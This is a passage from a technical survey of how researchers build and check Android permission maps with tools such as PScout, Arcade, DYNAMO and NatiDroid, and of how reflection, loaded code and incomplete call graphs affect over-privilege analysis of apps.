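These extra mappings make the map look larger but should rarely change the verdict on an app. A duplicate lists the same permissions under another name, which can be useful if an app calls the stub directly. A method that no app can call never appears in C, so its permissions never enter R.

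False entries for methods that apps do call are more serious. Luo compared 1,314 methods that appeared both in PScout's map and in one made with HeapHelper, Luo's own tool. PScout listed more permissions for 434 of them (about a third), and Luo confirmed the differences by hand. The comparison covers Android 5.0, so the proportion may differ for 4.1.1, but it suggests that many false entries remain after the duplicates and internal methods are removed.

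The documented calls show the same problem on a smaller scale. Backes and colleagues give the number of permissions that each tool listed per call in Android 4.1.1:

| Permissions listed | Calls in PScout | Calls in Axplorer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 365 | 314 |
| Two | 46 | 34 |
| Three | 33 | 4 |
| Four or more | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 469 | 352 |

The number of calls with three or more permissions fell from 58 to 4. Backes and colleagues checked all these calls by hand and found that none needs more than three permissions. Several of PScout's longest permission lists were for `ConnectivityManager`, a class that controls network connections. For this class, PScout had connected messages to too many handlers or failed to find the branch that a message selects.

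The totals also differ because of how each tool counted methods. PScout treated some hidden methods as documented, which inflated its count for Bluetooth and NFC (short-range wireless). Axplorer listed more calls for changing the wallpaper because it counted methods again in each of 18 subclasses that inherit them.

### Reading types from a running phone

Points-to analysis still relies on guesses in many cases. HeapHelper replaces some of them with facts from a running phone. Luo started Android, waited until the services were ready and saved a copy of their memory. The copy shows the actual type of each object that existed at that moment, so HeapHelper can connect a virtual call directly to its target.

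To build the call graph for Android 5.0, Luo needed the types of 17,867 objects. The snapshot contained 6,270 of those objects, and Luo used points-to analysis to find the types of the rest. When Luo also tried points-to analysis on the 6,270, it gave more than one possible type for 4,372 of them. For one variable, it gave 36 possible types, while the snapshot contained only one.

Using a snapshot brings back some of the uncertainty of testing, because a variable may hold a different kind of object later. Luo saw this happen with the variable that had 36 possible types, which held one kind of screen layout before some apps were installed and another kind afterwards. But nine snapshots, taken from three phones at different times, all produced the same permission map. This is reassuring about ordinary use, though it doesn't rule out a change that none of the nine captured.

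### Arcade: recording when a permission is needed

Some of Axplorer's remaining long lists come from calls whose required permissions depend on their arguments. For example, `setNetworkPreference()` takes a number that determines which kinds of connection it shuts down. Shutting down Bluetooth tethering requires both Bluetooth permissions, while shutting down other connections requires no additional permission. A map that stores one set of permissions for the call has to include the Bluetooth permissions for every app that makes the call.

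Aafer, Tao and colleagues, in *Precise Android API Protection Mapping Derivation and Reasoning*, built a tool that records these conditions. The tool, Arcade, is path-sensitive, which means that it keeps the different routes through a method separate instead of combining everything it finds on them. For each call, it works as follows:

1. Make a graph of the statements in the code and the order in which they can run.
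2. Keep the security checks and the statements that decide which checks run, and remove everything else. Tests that only reject invalid input go too.
3. Add two endings, one where the system grants access and one where it refuses.
4. Follow every route to the first ending. Join the conditions on a single route with AND, and join the routes with OR.
5. Simplify the resulting logical formula.

The method behind `TelephonyManager.listen()`, which notifies an app about changes in the phone's state, shows the benefit. The app passes a value that specifies the changes it wants to hear about. In Android 7.1, the rule for two of these options is:

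| The app asks about | It needs |
|---|---|
| Cell location | ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION |
| Data connection | READ_PHONE_STATE or READ_PRIVILEGED_PHONE_STATE |
| Both | ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION, and either of the other two |

Axplorer's entry for this call lists these three permissions and a fourth, READ_PRECISE_PHONE_STATE, and anyone who uses the map has to treat all four as required. If an app uses the call only to get cell location but also declares READ_PHONE_STATE, the map hides the excess permission and makes the app seem to lack two others that it doesn't need.

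The conditions may also explain the possible bug that Felt and colleagues noted in Android 2.2, where `listen()` seemed to accept either the coarse location permission or READ_PHONE_STATE. If the older code worked like that of version 7.1, each permission protected a different kind of notification, so the two weren't alternatives.

Arcade also records checks on who is calling. For example, an app needs the CONNECTIVITY_INTERNAL permission to change another app's policy on unencrypted traffic, but not to change its own. Similarly, some calls require a permission only when they affect another person's account on a shared device. PScout and Axplorer omit these conditions and list the permission as if every caller needed it. Aafer and colleagues found conditional protection in about 41% of protected calls across four versions of Android, from 6.0 to 7.1.

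To use such a map, an analyst must also find the arguments that an app passes, because taking the union of the entries is no longer enough. Aafer and colleagues find the arguments by tracing values through the app's code. They then give the arguments and the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver lists the combinations of permissions that would satisfy the formula, and Arcade chooses the least powerful one. If an app calls `listen()` to get information about the data connection, Arcade chooses READ_PHONE_STATE, because only system apps can hold the alternative.

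In 12,043 system apps from 62 phone images, this approach found an average of 8.3 unneeded permissions per over-privileged app, compared with 5.7 using Axplorer's map. The difference comes from permissions that a plain list counts as needed on every path.

However, the arguments aren't always visible in the code. If an app reads a value from a setting or receives it from the user, Arcade allows for any value. The solver may then choose one that requires fewer permissions than the app will need when it runs, which causes a false warning. The usefulness of a conditional map is therefore limited by the analysis of the app that supplies its conditions.

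## How the maps fared when they were checked

Nobody can say exactly how many entries in a permission map are wrong, because Google has never published a complete list to compare it with. Researchers have instead compared maps with the permissions that developers declare, with other maps, and with the behaviour of a running phone. All three comparisons are imperfect, because developers declare permissions they don't need and forget ones they do, two maps can have the same gaps, and a test covers only some of the paths through the code.

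### PScout and the developers of 1,260 apps

Au and colleagues used all three substitutes to check PScout's map of Android 2.2. They took 1,260 apps from Google's app market, collected the framework calls in each one and looked up the permissions that the map listed for them. In 543 apps, the developer had declared at least one permission that the map didn't list for the app's calls. Using Stowaway's map on the same calls, they found 564 such apps. With either map, about half of these apps had one extra permission, and 95% had fewer than four.

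PScout's far larger map lowered the total by only 21 apps, since most of its extra entries are for undocumented calls that few apps use. The close agreement is encouraging, but comparing the maps can't expose an entry missing from both.

An extra permission may be the developer's mistake, or it may mean the map is missing an entry. To find out which, Au and colleagues replaced each app's declared permissions with PScout's shorter list and ran the app. A permission error would mean the map had left something out. They operated the apps with a UI fuzzer, a program that reads the buttons and fields on each screen, infers what kind of screen it is and chooses an action. On a login screen, for example, it typed the details of an account the researchers had created and pressed the login button.

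The fuzzer triggered no permission errors, but it left much of the apps' code untested. It reached more than 70% of both the screen elements and the known framework calls in only half of the apps. It ran on a version of Android for desktop processors that lacked telephony, text messaging and GPS. It also couldn't set off code that waits for an outside event, such as a message from another app. If the map had lacked SEND_SMS for the birthday app's text-message call, this test would probably not have revealed the omission.

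The researchers looked for false entries using R − D, the permissions that an app seems to need but doesn't declare. PScout's map produced at least one such permission for 1,072 apps, or 85% of the sample, and Stowaway's map did so for 924. Many apps probably use a call only in situations where it needs fewer permissions than the map lists, since it's unlikely that so many published apps were broken. R − D is the difference that matters most for agent tools, so it is worrying that most apps had such permissions even with Stowaway's map, which should contain few false entries.

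Au and colleagues then counted map entries instead of apps. The apps used 292 entries, and the researchers accepted an entry if any app that made the call had declared the permission. That left 31 entries. They accepted seven of these because Stowaway's map also contained them, and four more after reading the code. One of those four calls accepts either of the two location permissions, and the other three need a permission only when the system is in a certain internal state. The remaining 20 entries, 7% of the 292, may be false.

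The researchers' test is too lenient to support their claim that 7% is an upper bound. A developer declares permissions for the whole app, so a declaration doesn't show which call needs the permission. If the map wrongly listed INTERNET for some call, a single app that made the call and went online for another reason would confirm the entry. The 292 entries are also less than 2% of the map. In Luo's later comparison, PScout listed too many permissions for about a third of the methods. This suggests that the map as a whole was less accurate than the part these apps used, although Luo studied a newer version of Android.

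### DYNAMO: testing Arcade's map on running phones

Arcade's map faced a more direct test in 2021, when Dawoud and Bugiel compared it with one they had made by running the calls. Their tool, DYNAMO, calls the methods of system services from an app without special rights, much as Stowaway did. It doesn't need a modified copy of Android, because it changes how selected methods behave while the system is running. For each call, it works as follows:

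1. Choose arguments from a short list of values, such as null, −1, 0 and the names of installed apps. A parameter called `packageName`, for example, gets only app names.
2. Make the call and record any permission check that fails.
3. Repeat the call, this time making the system answer that the app holds that permission. If another check fails further on, record it and repeat.
4. When no more checks fail, try other arguments and other identities, such as the system itself or an app in a second user's profile.

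Step 3 lets DYNAMO find several checks on the same path, whereas an ordinary test would stop at the first refusal. DYNAMO also records the chain of method calls that led to each check and discards the check if the chain doesn't start with the call under test. This filters out the stray checks that had been a problem for Stowaway.

Testing Android 6.0.1 took about four weeks on two phones and four emulators. DYNAMO found security checks in 1,294 of the 2,057 calls it tested, while Arcade's published map listed 1,198 protected calls out of 4,189. Both counts of protected calls include calls that check who the caller is without requiring a permission. The two maps had 951 protected calls in common. Dawoud and Bugiel compared these automatically, then read the code wherever the entries conflicted or DYNAMO had found fewer checks.

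They also sent their results to Arcade's developers, who corrected the tool and released a new map. It contained new information about 217 calls, 182 of which were also in DYNAMO's map.

| Result | Original map: 951 shared calls | New information: 182 shared calls |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps had the same checks | 724 | 118 |
| Arcade lacked checks that DYNAMO found | 101 | 21 |
| Arcade's entry was wrong | 30 | 6 |
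| DYNAMO missed checks that Arcade had | 73 | 21 |
| Unresolved | 23 | 16 |

The maps agreed on 76.1% of the shared calls in the original comparison and 64.8% in the second. This agreement is strong evidence, but not proof. When Dawoud and Bugiel inspected over 300 of DYNAMO's entries by hand, they found some missing checks, and they don't know how many more there are in the rest of the map.

The 101 calls for which Arcade lacked checks (10.6%) are surprising, because static analysis is supposed to include too much rather than too little. Arcade missed some of them because it takes the same shortcut as PScout and ignores checks that come after a service has cleared the caller's identity. Dawoud and Bugiel give the example of `getScanResults()`, which returns nearby WiFi networks. The service saves the app's identity, clears it, and then checks whether the saved identity holds ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION.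 The app needs the permission, but Arcade stops before it reaches the check.

Arcade also followed calls between services incompletely, and it sometimes removed a check from its graph because it hadn't identified it as relevant to security.

Of Arcade's 30 wrong entries, 13 listed permissions that the calls don't enforce. The other 17 listed the wrong permission, and Arcade's developers attributed these errors to mistakes in working out permission names from the code. Ordinary apps can request the permissions involved in 12 of the 30 calls, so a developer who trusted the map could have declared more permissions than the app needed.

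The larger gaps were outside the shared calls. DYNAMO found 343 protected calls that Arcade's map lacked altogether. Nearly two-thirds of them belonged to services such as WiFi and Telecom, whose compiled files Arcade's developers had left out of the analysis. In the other direction, DYNAMO missed 247 calls that Arcade had listed:

- 131 belonged to services that an app can reach only through another service. DYNAMO had looked only for services in Android's central directory.
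- 113 needed arguments or earlier calls that DYNAMO didn't supply, or had checks in code that it didn't reach.
- 3 turned out to have no protection, so Arcade's entries were false.

Without those three, the two maps together contain about 1,540 protected calls. Arcade's map lacked 22% of them and DYNAMO's lacked 16%, and the true shares are probably higher because some calls may be missing from both. Part of Arcade's shortfall may be because its developers did not release the full map. Their paper reports 1,519 protected calls, over 300 more than the published file contains.

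About 60% of the calls missing from one map or the other belonged to services the tool had never examined, so a better call graph or better test arguments would not have found them. One therefore has to check whether the tool received all the code before judging its analysis.

### Permission checks in C and C++ code

Axplorer and Arcade also left out part of the framework by design, because they analyze only Java code. Some of Android's services, including those for the camera and media playback, are written in C++. An app can open the camera with the Java method `openCamera()`, but the check for the CAMERA permission is in a C++ file. An analysis of the Java code alone finds no check, so the call appears to need no permission. Au and colleagues had handled four such permissions by hand.

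*NATIDROID* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) automated this work. Its tool first finds the places where Java code passes a request to C or C++ code. Some of these requests go through Binder, and others use the Java Native Interface, for which Android keeps tables that pair each Java method with a C or C++ function. The tool searches forward from each of these functions for a security check. If it finds one, it traces the Java side back to the framework calls that can lead there.

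For Android 7.0, NatiDroid added 449 calls to the 1,585 in Arcade's map or the 2,115 in Axplorer's. The additions across four Android versions involve only twelve permissions, but these include CAMERA, RECORD_AUDIO and INTERNET. The researchers compared 182 randomly chosen entries with the source code and found no mistakes. With a sample of that size, the true share of wrong entries is probably below 2%, if they read the code correctly. The sample can't show how many calls NatiDroid missed.

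Li and colleagues then searched for over-privilege in 9,475 apps from Google Play and 937 apps that phone makers had preinstalled. They did this with each Java map alone, and again with NatiDroid's entries added. If a permission seemed unnecessary the first time but not the second, they counted it as a false warning.

| Apps | Java map | False warnings | Apps with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
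| Google Play | Arcade | 8,063 | 71.5% |
| Google Play | Axplorer | 7,894 | 71.4% |
| Preinstalled | Arcade | 357 | 22.2% |
| Preinstalled | Axplorer | 309 | 21.0% |

The INTERNET permission accounted for more than 80% of the false warnings about Google Play apps. NatiDroid found only 20 entries for this permission, so a few missing entries caused over 6,600 false warnings. One entry is the media player's `setDataSource()` call, which sets what to play. The C++ code checks for INTERNET if the address begins with "http://", "https://" or "rtsp://".

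These figures overstate how much a careful analyst would have got wrong. A map of the framework's own checks isn't enough to judge whether an app needs INTERNET, because the Linux kernel also enforces that permission. Excluding INTERNET, Arcade's map still gave 1,402 false warnings about Google Play apps: 623 for RECORD_AUDIO, 424 for MODIFY_AUDIO_SETTINGS and 355 for CAMERA. Some of the INTERNET warnings may also have been correct. If an app chooses the address while running, the analysis can't show whether `setDataSource()` will open a website or a local file.

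The choice of Java map made a bigger difference than the missing C++ checks. With NatiDroid's entries added, Google Play apps averaged 6.0 unneeded permissions according to Arcade's map, but only 3.5 according to Axplorer's. Adding the entries had lowered each average by less than one. Li and colleagues also reviewed 100 apps by hand, but their review doesn't show which map is more accurate. For 95 of the apps, the reviewers judged the calls by the conditions in the maps, so they would have repeated any mistake the maps contained. They tested the other five by removing the permissions in question and running the apps, which still worked.

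Missing entries also hid security problems. An app can leave one of its components open to other apps, and if that component uses the camera, another app may be able to record video without holding the CAMERA permission. To find such components, Li and colleagues compared the dangerous permissions a component's calls need with the permissions it requires of its callers. They found no vulnerable components in 739 preinstalled apps using Arcade's map alone, and 22 after adding NatiDroid's entries.

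One of them was in a messaging app on Huawei phones. Its open service could record video and sound and save them where other apps could read them. To use it, another app needed only a permission meant for answering phone calls with a text message. The Java-only maps had no entries for the API calls for recording, so the service appeared not to use the camera or microphone.

### Google's own documentation

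Google could make much of this work unnecessary by documenting the permissions itself. Since Android 6.0, it has had a standard annotation for this, `@RequiresPermission`, which framework developers place on a method to name the permissions it needs. Programs can collect these annotations, and the online documentation comes from the same source code.

Dawoud and Bugiel used DYNAMO to check the annotations in Android 10. They linked 301 annotated methods to calls in the system services. Finding methods that should have an annotation but don't is harder to automate, so they looked at three large services chosen at random, which handle WiFi, network connections and audio. They identified 138 methods there that call a system service but had no information about permissions.

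Of these 439 methods, 66 had incomplete documentation:

- 29 had annotations that covered only some of the paths through the code, though an app could reach the others by passing different arguments.
- 6 named some of the permissions in the annotation and described the rest in ordinary text.
- 31 needed a permission but had no documentation of it.

Another 9 methods had annotations naming permissions that Android doesn't enforce. For 178 methods, the annotation matched DYNAMO's result. DYNAMO couldn't map another 50, so there may be errors that it didn't detect. (The paper's breakdown doesn't account for 29 of the 301 annotated methods.)

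The 31 undocumented requirements are the most troubling result. More than a fifth of the methods that seemed to need no permission did need one, so a missing annotation is poor evidence that a call is unprotected. These methods include `getScanResults()`, the WiFi call that Arcade's shortcut would miss.

Dawoud and Bugiel found three causes of the errors. People write the annotations by hand, they don't always update them when a service changes, and the format can't express that a permission depends on an argument. When the researchers reported the errors, Google began correcting them.

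Coverage has improved a great deal since Android 2.2, when the documentation gave permissions for 78 methods. *Bamboo* counts annotated methods in the source code and on the documentation website:

| Android version | Annotated in the source code | Annotated on the website |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65 | 13 |
| 10 | 698 | 57 |
| 15 | 1,076 | 165 |

The website figures leave out methods whose permissions appear only in the descriptive text. A developer can read that text, but a program that collects annotations won't find it.

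### Mapping permissions with a language model

Maps soon go out of date, and few researchers can update someone else's. Solanki and colleagues say work on them has stagnated, and they found no public source code for Axplorer or Arcade. *Bamboo*, from October 2025, describes a cheaper approach in which a language model reads each Java method in Android's source code, along with its comments, and predicts whether the method needs a permission. Under one prompt, the model looks for calls that involve permissions, and under another, it infers the need from what the method does. Processing a version of Android took about 25 hours and cost about 50 dollars with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

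A language model then writes test code for the methods that seem to need a permission, sometimes with help from a person. The researchers run each test on an emulated phone and look for an error message that names the missing permission. Such an error can confirm a prediction, but the tests won't catch every real check, because Dawoud and Bugiel found that some calls respond to a missing permission by returning less data or a default value, or by stopping without an error.

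For Android 6, the tool reported 2,234 methods that need permissions, nearly twice Arcade's 1,198. These included 929 of Arcade's methods and 1,305 that Arcade did not list. The tool did better against NatiDroid's list for Android 10, finding 264 of 282 methods.

The 1,305 additions are hard to interpret. Even if they include all 343 calls that DYNAMO had found and Arcade lacked, at least 962 appear in neither of those maps. Some may be protected calls that everyone else missed. The tool reads private methods as well as public ones, so others may be the same operations listed again at another layer, as happened with PScout. The rest would be false entries. *Bamboo* gives neither the share of predictions that passed the tests nor an error rate for the finished map, so its higher count doesn't show that the map is better.

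In `com/android/server`, a package that contains much of the code for Android's system services, the number of mappings fell from 956 in Android 14 to 96 in Android 15. *Bamboo* attributes the fall mainly to Google's reorganisation of the code. But the count would also have fallen if the tool had failed to extract most of the package's methods, so this result in particular needs checking.

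## Finding the calls an app makes, and the problem of reflection

Besides a permission map, the comparison needs C, the set of framework calls that an app can make. The analyst usually has to get C from the compiled app because few developers publish their source code. Felt and colleagues designed several of Stowaway's steps to include too much rather than risk missing a call and giving a false warning.

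### Listing the calls in the compiled code

An Android package contains one or more DEX files, which hold the app's code in the compact form that Android runs. Stowaway uses Dedexer to turn these files into readable instructions. Each call instruction names a class and a method, so Stowaway can look up most calls in its map directly.

Inheritance makes some calls harder to recognise. Suppose the birthday app's `GreetingScreen` class extends Android's `Activity` class, and the app calls `GreetingScreen.startActivity()`. If the developer wrote a `startActivity()` method for `GreetingScreen`, the call runs the app's own code. Otherwise it runs the method that `GreetingScreen` inherits from Android. Stowaway tracks which Android classes the app's classes extend to determine whose code will run.

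Stowaway lists the framework calls in all the app's code, including code that never runs. To leave out dead code, Felt and colleagues would have had to model how Android starts the parts of an app and calls their methods. If the birthday app still contains code from its unshipped feature, Stowaway counts WRITE_CONTACTS as needed, although no user can trigger that code.

### Inferring permissions from strings and layouts

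Some permissions depend on the data an app passes to a call or on files outside its code. For these, Stowaway looks for indirect evidence:

| Protected resource | Evidence that Stowaway accepts | How it can overstate the need |
|---|---|---|
| Content Providers | A string that begins with `content://`, or a known constant that stands for such an address | It counts the permissions for every operation at that address |
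| Protected Intents | An Intent that the app sends or registers to receive, or, if the analysis can't identify one, any string that matches a protected Intent's name | The app may use the string for something else |
| Internet access | A WebView, the component that displays a web page inside an app, in the code or in a layout file | The app may never show that screen |
| Memory card | The text "sdcard" in the code or an XML file, or a call that returns the card's path | The text may belong to a help message |

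Stowaway deliberately overestimates the permissions an app needs for Content Providers. An app can read or change a provider's data in many ways, and Stowaway can't detect which of them the app uses, so it counts the permissions for every operation at each address the app mentions. The birthday app only reads the contacts list, but Stowaway would count WRITE_CONTACTS as well as READ_CONTACTS and would fail to report WRITE_CONTACTS as excess. Felt and colleagues did not measure how often this happened in real apps.

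Stowaway's handling of Intents can also miss things. To find Intents, Stowaway relies on ComDroid, a tool that some of the same researchers had built to study messages between apps. ComDroid follows each Intent from its creation to the point where the app sends it, but through at most one call to another method. Stowaway also can't detect a permission that another developer's app requires of any app that sends it an Intent, because that requirement is in the other developer's app.

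### How reflection hides a call

With reflection, an app can look up a method by name and call it through a general-purpose method called `invoke`. Here are two ways in which the birthday app might send its greeting, with most arguments left out:

```
// The method's name is in the code
Method m = SmsManager.class.getMethod("sendTextMessage", ...);
m.invoke(sms, ...);

// The method's name comes from a file
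String name = settings.getProperty("greeting.method");
Method m = SmsManager.class.getMethod(name, ...);
m.invoke(sms, ...);
```

If the file contains the name `sendTextMessage`, both versions send a text message and need SEND_SMS. Neither version contains an ordinary call to `sendTextMessage`, so a simple list of calls would include only `getMethod` and `invoke`, which need no permission. When the name is in the code, an analysis can follow the string to `invoke` and add the missing call to C. When the name comes from a file, the code doesn't show which method will run.

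An analyst could ignore the unresolved call, but SEND_SMS would then drop out of R and cause a false warning. The analyst could instead assume that the app may call any method of `SmsManager`. That is reasonable when the class is known, but if the class name also comes from the file, the analyst would have to assume that the app may call any method in the framework. R would then contain every permission in the map, so the analysis could never find an excess permission.

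In *Taming Reflection*, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe RemoteKeyboard, an open-source app that reads a class name from the configuration file `telnetd.properties` while it runs. They consider the reflective call that uses this name impossible to resolve by static analysis.

Developers have ordinary reasons to use reflection. It lets one version of an app run on several versions of Android, for example by checking whether the phone has the text-to-speech class before using it. It also gives access to hidden framework methods and helps programs convert JSON or XML data into objects. Some developers use it to make their code harder to copy, and malware writers use it to evade scanners. For example, a test app that imitates a data leak joins the strings "setIme" and "i" to form a method name, so a search for the complete name finds nothing.

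### How Stowaway follows names

Stowaway reads each method's instructions in order and tracks string values and the objects that represent classes, methods, constructors and fields. When the code converts a string into a class, or gets a method from a class, Stowaway records the connection. If the app passes a value to another method, Stowaway can follow it through at most two levels of calls.

Felt and colleagues also supplied some facts about Android by hand. For instance, one table lists the kind of object that `getSystemService()` returns for each argument. Another gives the types of private variables in which framework classes keep hidden interfaces. An app can reach these variables only by reflection, which would otherwise obscure their types.

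The tracking fails in several situations:

- The method's name depends on a setting of the environment that can change.
- The app generates new bytecode while it runs.
- The app stores class or method objects in a hash table, or reaches the same array location through two references.
- The code jumps to another place, except for simple jumps at the end of a method.
- The app loops through a set of classes or methods and tests each one to decide which to call. Stowaway may keep only the last value that the app compared, which can be null.

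A more capable analysis could handle some of these cases, such as jumps and arrays, but it couldn't predict a setting the user hasn't chosen yet.

### Unresolved reflection and false warnings

Of the 900 apps in the main sample, 545 (61%) used reflection to make framework calls. Stowaway fully resolved those calls in 59% of these apps. The researchers dealt with another 117 apps by excluding calls to classes the app itself defined and by examining failures in 21 popular libraries by hand. The remaining 105 apps each had at least one call that the researchers could neither resolve nor dismiss.

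Stowaway reported excess permissions more often in those 105 apps:

| Reflection in the app | Apps | Apps with a warning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some calls unresolved | 105 | 56 | 53% |
| All calls handled | 440 | 151 | 34% |
| No reflection | 355 | 109 | 31% |

(These warnings add up to 316 apps, while the paper's text gives 323.)

The difference between 34% and 31% is small enough to be chance, so there is little sign that reflection causes trouble once the analysis has resolved it. The jump to 53% is too large to be chance. Felt and colleagues suggest that Stowaway may give more false warnings when it can't resolve a reflective call, or that apps that use reflection in complicated ways may actually have more unneeded permissions, perhaps because developers make more mistakes in complicated code.

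The researchers suspect both explanations are partly right. Their detailed review of 40 apps included only four with unresolved calls, and they don't believe those calls caused any false warnings. But when they later reviewed more apps, they found several false warnings that reflection had caused.

At the 34% rate, Stowaway would have flagged about 36 of the 105 apps instead of 56. Even if all 20 extra warnings were false, they would change the result for only about 2% of the whole sample. Unresolved calls therefore make the verdict on an individual app less reliable but don't greatly change the overall rate.

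### Reflection in apps and in the framework

*DroidRA*, by Li, Bissyandé and colleagues, examined 500 apps from Google Play, other markets and malware collections, and found reflective calls in 438 of them. This count includes calls that only get the name of a class. Calls to `invoke`, which runs a method chosen by reflection, appeared in 223 apps, about 14 times in each on average. Advertising libraries account for some of the reflection, but 382 of the 500 apps still contained reflective calls after the researchers excluded the common ones.

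Reflection is much rarer inside Android's own framework. Backes and colleagues counted 89 calls to Java's reflection package among the framework's 27,749 classes in Android 4.1.1, and 118 among its 46,192 classes in Android 5.1. Fewer than half of these calls involved methods, and many were in utility or debugging code. Only one class with entry points for apps used reflection, and Google later removed the method that used it. The library that developers program against had somewhat more, between 115 and 288 calls, mainly because of the classes that draw the user interface.

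Reflection is therefore a far bigger problem for the list of an app's calls than for the map. Framework developers also need it less, since they can call hidden methods directly and don't have to write one program for several versions of Android.

### Resolving more reflective calls

DroidRA, the tool that Li, Bissyandé and colleagues built, tracks the class name and the method name together. Suppose an app chooses `method1` of class `First` on one branch and `method2` of class `Second` on another. If an analysis tracked the classes and methods separately, it would have to consider four combinations, two of which can't occur. DroidRA keeps the two real pairs:

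{(First, method1), (Second, method2)}

After finding a reflective call's target, DroidRA adds an ordinary call to that target next to the reflective one. It places the new call behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, so the app behaves as before. A static analysis tool can't determine the condition's value, so it treats the added call as possible. Existing tools can therefore benefit from DroidRA without changes to their code.

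On average, the original version resolved 81.2% of the reflective calls it reached. Sun and colleagues improved it and tested the new version on 1,000 Google Play apps released after 2018. It failed or ran out of time on 152 of them. In the other 848, it reached 13,073 reflective calls and resolved 11,646, or 89%.

A resolved call can still have the wrong target. Sun and colleagues checked by hand the results for ten apps, two of which were versions of the same app. DroidRA reached 437 calls in these apps and resolved 369. It resolved 345 correctly, or 79% of the calls it reached. Most of the wrong targets involved fields, which have no arguments or return types to help identify them.

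An analysis can also resolve most reflective calls and still leave most apps with at least one unresolved. Nine of the ten apps had an unresolved call, because the apps averaged about 44 reflective calls each. Many of the unresolved calls may have nothing to do with permissions, but the analyst can't be sure without knowing which methods they invoke.

For most apps, resolving reflection changes the call graph very little. In the original sample of 500, DroidRA increased the number of edges by an average of 0.6% in graphs made with class hierarchy analysis and 3.8% in graphs made with Spark. But the effect on some apps was large. In `org.bl.cadone`, for example, DroidRA revealed paths to 16 framework calls that PScout's map listed as protected. Eight permissions protected these calls, and six of them were dangerous. If the developer had declared those permissions, and nothing else in the app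 needed them, an analysis without DroidRA would have reported them as unnecessary.

Some researchers avoid guessing the class and method names in reflective calls. According to *Ripple* (2016), a paper on analysing reflection when information is missing, a tool called Checker relies on developers to annotate names that aren't constants. Another tool, StaDynA, runs the app on a modified version of Android and logs the targets of its reflective calls. Annotations require the developer's cooperation, and a log contains only the targets the app used during the test.

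### Code loaded at run time and native code

Reflection hides the target of a call, but the target's code is usually available to read. An app can also load new code while it runs, from another file in its package or from a server. A tool that reads only the standard DEX files will miss all the framework calls in that code.

If the extra code is in the package, an analyst can look for it. DroidRA unpacks the app, opens every archive inside, whatever its file extension, and searches for the byte sequence that marks a DEX file. Sun and colleagues found extra code in 348 of the 1,000 malicious apps they sampled. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary apps. Much of the code also came from the same sources. The 1,014 archives had only 74 distinct file names, and one library appeared in 115 apps.

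Encryption can defeat this search. For example, `com.ivan.oneuninstall` contained an archive with an encrypted archive inside it, which the researchers couldn't open. DroidRA can insert stand-ins for missing classes so that other tools don't stop when they reach one. A stand-in method returns its arguments joined together, so a tool that traces private data can still follow the data through it. But the stand-in can't reveal which permissions the missing code needs.

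Analysing an app's package can't find calls in code that the app downloads later. Google Play forbids apps from replacing or updating their own code except through Google Play's update system, so such downloads may be rare among its apps, but analysts can't confirm that from the package.

Apps can also include native libraries, written in C or C++. These libraries use Android's system services through Java methods, so a list of all the Java calls should still include the protected ones. But if a native library in the birthday app opened an internet connection directly through the Linux kernel, the app would need the INTERNET permission, and the list would contain no Java call for that connection. DroidRA doesn't analyse native code, and Stowaway reads only DEX and XML files.

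### Methods missing from call graphs

Stowaway's list includes dead code. The obvious way to remove it is to build a call graph of the app and keep only the methods that can run. The graph needs starting points. An ordinary Java program starts at its `main` method, but an Android app has many starting points because Android calls the app's methods in response to events, such as a user opening a screen or pressing a button.

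Some of these connections are hard to see. For example, when an app calls `execute()` on a background task, Android runs the app's `doInBackground()` method, although no instruction in the app calls it. If the birthday app sends its greetings from `doInBackground()`, the tool's graph will leave out that method and the text-message call inside it, unless the tool's designers have accounted for this behaviour.

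In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) measured how much such graphs leave out. They collected the graphs that 13 tools built for 1,000 apps from 2023, with a limit of one hour per app. They then modified each app to log every method it ran, and operated it for five minutes with Monkey, which generates random input. A method that ran must be reachable, so if a tool's graph lacked it, the tool had missed it.

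On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. Only 126 apps were simple enough for every tool to analyse, and Samhi and colleagues used these for a direct comparison. Some of their results were:

| Tool | How it builds the graph | Average number of executed methods missed per app |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid | Class hierarchy analysis | 1,294 |
| DroidRA | Class hierarchy analysis | 1,295 |
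| NatiDroid | Class hierarchy analysis | 1,299 |
| FlowDroid | Spark | 1,965 |
| DroidRA | Spark | 1,933 |
| SootFX | Spark | 2,641 |

In this comparison, DroidRA's graphs are based on FlowDroid, a tool for detecting leaks of private data. Resolving reflection recovered few of the missing methods. It recovered 32 per app with Spark, less than 2% of those missing, and none on average with class hierarchy analysis.

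The choice of algorithm had a much larger effect. In apps, Spark missed about 50% more methods than class hierarchy analysis did, although Bartel and colleagues had needed Spark to get a usable map of the framework. Missing starting points may be the cause, as they were when Spark at first discarded most of the framework's methods. When a starting point is missing, Spark also loses the objects created there and the calls made through them.

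Samhi and colleagues found that missing starting points were a major cause. About a sixth of the methods that ran had no caller inside the app, and the tools overlooked about a third of these. Overlooking one such method can make a tool miss hundreds of others that it leads to. Many of the omissions involved Flutter and Unity, two frameworks for building apps that run on several kinds of device. These frameworks call the app's methods according to their own rules, which the tools don't account for.

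A list of Android's own callbacks helped little. The researchers compared the methods that ran with 19,510 possible callbacks found by an earlier tool, EdgeMiner, and only 379 of about 1.08 million methods matched. This count understates the benefit because it leaves out any further methods that the 379 would have led to. Still, it suggests that a list of Android's callbacks can't make up for missing knowledge of other frameworks.

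Seven of the 13 tools had a simpler fault. They read only the main DEX file in each package, so they missed about 10,000 methods per app. The seven included NatiDroid and ArpDroid, which looks for mistakes in how apps handle run-time permissions. Arcade's map had lacked whole services for a similar reason.

The 61% figure needs some care, partly because the average includes SootFX, which missed nearly everything because it recognised only one kind of starting point. The test runs also covered just 8% of each app's methods on average. Samhi and colleagues argue that longer runs would have revealed more omissions. The number would rise, but the percentage might not, because a short random run spends much of its time on start-up code, where Android and other frameworks often call an app's methods directly. The tools might do better on the rest of the app.

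The study also counts methods rather than permissions. Many of the missing methods only set up objects, and a permission stays in R if the analysis finds another call that needs it. Still, the gaps affect security in practice. Scylla, a family of Android malware, uses the system's job scheduler to start its malicious code only under certain conditions. Just four of the 13 tools could trace a path to the point where that code starts.

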